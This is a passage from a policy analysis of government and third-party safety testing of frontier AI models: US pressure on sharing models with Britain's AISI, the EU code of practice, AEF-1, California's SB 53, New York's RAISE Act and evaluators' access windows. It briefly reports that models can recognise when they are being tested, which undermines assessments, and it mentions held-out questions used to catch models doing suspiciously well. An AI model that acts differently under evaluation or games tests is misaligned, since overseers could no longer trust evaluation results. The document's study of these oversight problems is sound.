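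| Narayan's lobbying changed the administration's mind | The Telegraph reported it, while Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles |

Butcher also writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a request. "Request" fits Politico's account better, and no report mentions a legal instrument like the one Anthropic received in June.

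The timing makes it uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. It could have done so only if it came by 1 September. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, and Politico named OpenAI as one of the companies that received the request. OpenAI may have given AISI the model before the White House objected, or officials may have approached Anthropic earlier. Anthropic may also have chosen to be careful on its own, since it had needed the government's agreement to restore its previous Mythos model and wanted help to offer the new one more widely.

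### How a request can work like a rule

A government can pressure a company without threatening it openly if the company can guess what might happen if it refuses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would lose 5 units from delaying a launch and 100 from a punishment like the June directive. The risk of punishment lowers the developer's breakdown payoff, meaning what it can expect if it refuses, so it should agree to the delay if refusing raises the chance of punishment by more than five percentage points.

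The same threat can also stop a developer from sharing a model. Suppose giving AISI early access is worth 6 to the developer, because AISI finds flaws and good relations with Britain are useful, but the White House has asked the developer to wait.

| How much defying the White House raises the chance of punishment | Expected loss | Asked to delay a launch, at a cost of 5 | Asked to withhold a model from AISI, when sharing is worth 6 |
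|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 | Refuses, because 1 is less than 5 | Shares it and gains 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 10 percentage points | 10 | Agrees, because 10 is more than 5 | Withholds it, because 6 − 10 = −4 |

A developer that fears its government may therefore allow more testing at home and less abroad. AISI could try to make its tests more valuable, but in the second row they would have to be worth more than 10 to outweigh the threat. British ministers would do better to talk to the White House than to the company, as the Telegraph credits Narayan with doing.

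A developer's reason to agree to a government request depends on how much agreeing lowers its risk of punishment, not just on how severe the punishment would be. If punishment would mean a loss of 100, and its probability is 11% after a refusal and 8% after agreement, refusing adds only 3 to the expected loss. The developer should then refuse a delay that would mean a loss of 5. The directive against Anthropic could have weakened the incentive to agree, since it targeted a company that had let the government test its model. OpenAI's experience suggested that agreeing helps, because it agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 and was able to sell the model to everyone 13 days later.

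Punishing a developer also has drawbacks for the government. Withdrawing Fable 5 took it away from American customers too, and restrictions on American models help Chinese competitors. When Kimi K3 came out in July, David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, warned, "This is how you lose the AI race" (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). As Chinese models improve, a threat to withdraw American ones should become less believable. But a developer can't rely on that, because the administration has already carried out such a threat once despite these drawbacks.

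The possibility of future laws can put similar pressure on companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by 30 September Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. A company might sign because it agrees with the text, or because it hopes that keeping a mild promise will prevent a stricter law.

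Like other arguments about bargaining power, this explanation is uncertain because outsiders don't know how likely the companies thought punishment was, and the companies may have agreed with some of the requests. OpenAI's complaints about the GPT-5.6 process make its motives clearer than most companies'. In the British case, it would help to know whether each company resumed sharing models as soon as the White House allowed it, because a company that did probably hadn't wanted to stop.

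### Voluntary cooperation or informal licensing?

The administration can defend the word "voluntary". The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and nobody has publicly identified a company that the government punished for declining a review. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, with no reported dispute. The government can also change its requests with each new model, which it can't do with a statute, and new models can create dangers faster than Congress can legislate.

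Critics reply that companies cannot practically refuse and have no published criteria to meet. The Next Web argued that if companies need approval for their partner lists, the government controls the distribution of frontier AI without legislation or a regulator. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology and called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

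OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to its first customers can fairly be called "informal licensing", because those customers needed the government's approval and OpenAI couldn't explain what the government was looking for. The arrangement was temporary, but in one respect it was worse for the company than a formal licence, which normally comes with written conditions and a way to appeal. It is less clear whether the term fits the August framework, because too little of the framework is public to tell what happens if a company declines to take part or officials dislike what they find.

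The government is justified in keeping its hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help a developer train a model to do well on them without making it safer, and might show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous. But these reasons don't apply to the name of the office that makes the decision, the length of the review or the way to challenge a result. Publishing those details would give companies a clearer choice and let outsiders see whether officials were treating rival companies alike.

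Anthropic, which has suffered most from the current system, wants a different one. In its statement on the June directive, it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, also complained that the United States lacked a predictable process set out in law. He thought a voluntary framework that covered only closed models would concentrate the uncertainty on a few companies.

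In Britain, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute which relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to leave AISI out because the test was inconvenient, but it would help much less if a foreign government blocked access. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to submit, the company would probably keep the model out of Britain. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it wouldn't have got AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

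## How unwritten practice is turned into standards and law

A law on testing has to specify who tests a model, what they may see and how long they get. Rule-writers have borrowed many of these details from what developers and evaluators already do. Companies may also adopt a rule they expect before anyone can enforce it.

### Borrowing in both directions

In 2023, companies agreed to keep no logs when the British government tested their models. The EU's code of practice, published two years later, similarly bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission. The drafters may have come up with this rule independently, but much of the code had precedents. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, matched its safety measures to things companies were already doing.

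Developers also offer their practices to standard-setters. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to add guidance on advanced general-purpose models to a draft testing standard. It suggested that NIST describe the practices that had emerged, and pointed to four reports in which it had documented many of them.

Rules also influence company practice, starting while they are still drafts. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that a company can copy and fill in to meet the EU code. METR published an earlier version based on the code's third draft, so a company could start rewriting its policy before the code was final. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company now has a separate governance framework that applies parts of its existing safety policy to specific regulatory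 duties.

Some people work on several of these texts. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU code's safety chapter. Conrad Stosz, who also co-wrote the report, is the first author of AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 contributors, including developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in some other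 way.

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported. There was later talk of dropping outside evaluation, but the final version kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), qualified independent outsiders must evaluate a model as well as the developer's own staff, with two exceptions:

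- **Similar models.** A developer can do without outsiders if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or that was on sale before the code came out. The new model must not create a materially different kind of danger, and its scores on relevant benchmarks can be at most slightly higher.
- **No evaluator available.** A developer can go ahead if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

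The code goes beyond known practice. Evaluators should get access to the model's internal calculations where appropriate. They should also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the code lists at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. They must also be financially independent of the developer, which might rule out a firm that gets much of its income from that developer.

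Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For companies that signed the code of practice, the Commission will focus on whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not postpone these enforcement powers.

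### A standard written by evaluators

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. The first version, dated December 2025, is still current. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and would ideally see its internals. They also need enough computing power and time for exploratory tests, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard also covers pay that depends on results and when evaluators should step aside over a conflict of interest.

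SecureBio, a member of the Forum, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and never accepts funding that depends on its findings. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio also discloses how long it had with each model, which is why the dates of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra are public. Some of its practices go beyond AEF-1, such as keeping a set of test questions that it shares with nobody, to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the others.

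Much of this was already good practice among evaluators, and AEF-1 adds a common minimum. If one evaluator refuses payment that depends on results, a developer can hire another, but it has less choice if all the good ones refuse. A ready-made standard should also shorten negotiations, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But nobody can impose AEF-1 on a developer. An evaluator can only decline the work or tell readers that its access was inadequate, and evaluators outside the Forum can still accept worse terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that the standard assumes the evaluator already has access, so it does little for one who can't get any.

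### California and New York

California's SB 53 turned two existing practices, the safety framework and the system card, into legal duties for the largest developers. These developers must publish a framework and follow it, and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The law also requires them to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

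SB 53 does not require outside testing. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and say in each transparency report how far they were involved. A developer could comply by writing that they weren't involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

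New York's RAISE Act has much the same structure but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All developers of these models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a framework. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

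New York has exempted the incident reports from its public records law. This may make companies more candid with officials, but secret reports will do little to sustain an informal norm.

### The government evaluators' guidance

AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the EU. Its members adopted that name in 2025. In December of that year, they met industry representatives in San Diego and reached a preliminary consensus on good testing practice. NIST (2026) says the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The finished guidance came out in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first such document.

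The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* explains how to choose an existing automated test, get the best performance out of a model, keep records and find errors. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, long tasks by AI agents, tests of a model's inclinations and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Those make up most of what AISI, Apollo and SecureBio do before a major launch. The guidance is for evaluators, particularly new ones. It may make results from different countries easier to compare, but it does not set out what access or time a developer should give evaluators.

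The members don't have equal influence on how the network tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks but has no documented role in running a model.

| Text | Does it require outside testing? | Time for evaluators | Who can enforce it? | Position in December 2026 |
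|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, with two exceptions | At least 20 business days for most tests | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Enforceable for new models |
| AEF-1 | No, it sets conditions for tests that take place | Sufficient time | Nobody, though evaluators can refuse work | In voluntary use |
| SB 53 | No, only disclosure | None set | California's attorney general | In force since January |
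| RAISE Act | No, only frameworks and reports | None set | New York's attorney general | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Network guidance | No | None set | Nobody | Published in July |

### Twenty business days and one week

The median published access window for models released in 2026 is about five business days, a quarter of the code's 20. Only three of these windows are for models released after the Commission gained its powers in August, and they ranged from three to 15 business days.

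This gap is not enough to show that anyone broke the rules. The code ties the time to the risk and to how new the test is, and gives 20 business days only as an example of what suits most cases. An evaluator repeating an established test on a modest update may need much less. The exception for similar models might cover such an update, though it would be hard to apply to a launch that the developer advertises as a large advance. The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator doesn't cover one that found an evaluator and gave it three days, at least for the risk that evaluator examined. But another evaluator might have had longer with the same model without anyone publishing this.

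Where a company sells its model may also matter, because the AI Act covers models on the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, but Claude Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, so the restriction might not exclude METR's test from the code.

Evaluators have had far less time than the code's drafters thought most tests needed. Signatories must justify their methods to the Commission on request, so some developers may already have had to explain their shorter tests, but the public wouldn't necessarily know.

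### Whether developers write their own standard

Many of these rules depend on words such as "appropriate" and "best practice". One argument is that such words let the regulated companies set their own standard. Applied to the EU code, it goes like this:

1. Developers must give evaluators appropriate access, information and time, and they can do so by following best practice.
2. The code's glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most capable models.
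3. There are only a few such providers, and they can see from one another's system cards what the others do.
4. Most of them benefit from short tests and limited access.
5. If they all keep tests short, short tests become accepted practice and therefore satisfy the rule.

The second premise is the weak point because it leaves out half the definition. Best practice must also consist of the methods that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks", so a bad method doesn't qualify just because everyone uses it. For some purposes, such as drawing out everything a model can do, the code requires evaluators' methods to be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The 20 business days can't have come from companies' usual behaviour, since hardly any evaluator had ever had that long.

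But a regulator still needs the expertise to recognise when an accepted method isn't good enough, and regulators often lack it. The Commission appointed outside experts to draft the code, as the experts' statement on a Future of Life Institute website explains. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). AI also changes quickly. A list of hacking tests written into law in 2023, when models managed only apprentice-level tasks, would be useless now.

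This is a good reason to consult developers and to write rules that can change as methods improve, but not to let developers' agreement settle what counts as good enough, because evaluators have much of the same knowledge and different interests. In practice, developers can more easily afford to take part in drafting, while an evaluator funded by grants can't join as many committees. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into detailed criteria for assessors. Google supported RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a British think tank's proposal for shared tiers of access. Neither fact makes the resulting text biased.

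The argument works better against California's law, which requires each developer to follow a framework it wrote itself. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which promised outside testing of safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and good testers are available. An attorney general would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise. Companies also have a reason to promise less in a framework if it has legal force.

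### Minimum or ceiling

A written minimum can strengthen a norm by giving critics a definite rule to cite, as has begun to happen with the EU code. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the code's rules on evaluators with the practices of eight companies, including Meta, which hadn't signed it, and three Chinese developers. Apollo Research (2026) cited both the code and SB 53 in arguing that models' ability to recognise tests undermines the assessments these rules call for. CSET suggested that the code, as a minimum standard, might indicate what people will come to expect of developers worldwide.

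A minimum can also become a maximum, if companies that used to do more decide that complying is enough. METR's four weeks of access to GPT-5 began on 10 July 2025, the day the code came out, and no access window published since has been as long. So the code hasn't visibly lengthened tests, but it can't have held many to 20 days either, because hardly any were going to last longer.

Anthropic's decision to give METR permanent access is better evidence against a ceiling, since none of the five texts requires anything like it. Laws built around releases evidently didn't stop Anthropic from trying something closer to the regular, company-wide assessment that METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls much more promising.

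Some evidence suggests that written rules favour the cheaper parts of the practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation relied on self-assessment, while 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some overlap. Tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which are slow and expensive, appeared only twice. These figures don't show how strict each provision is or whether it replaced something better.

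Some US states are raising their minimum safety requirements. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and in November 2026 California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Under such a law, states couldn't require companies to do more than the federal rules, though companies could do so voluntarily.

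Now that the Commission can enforce its rules, access windows over the next year or two should give better evidence of whether the 20 days work as a minimum or a ceiling. If they work as a minimum, the shortest windows should lengthen and any longer ones should stay the same. If they work as a ceiling, developers that would have given an evaluator six weeks should start giving four.
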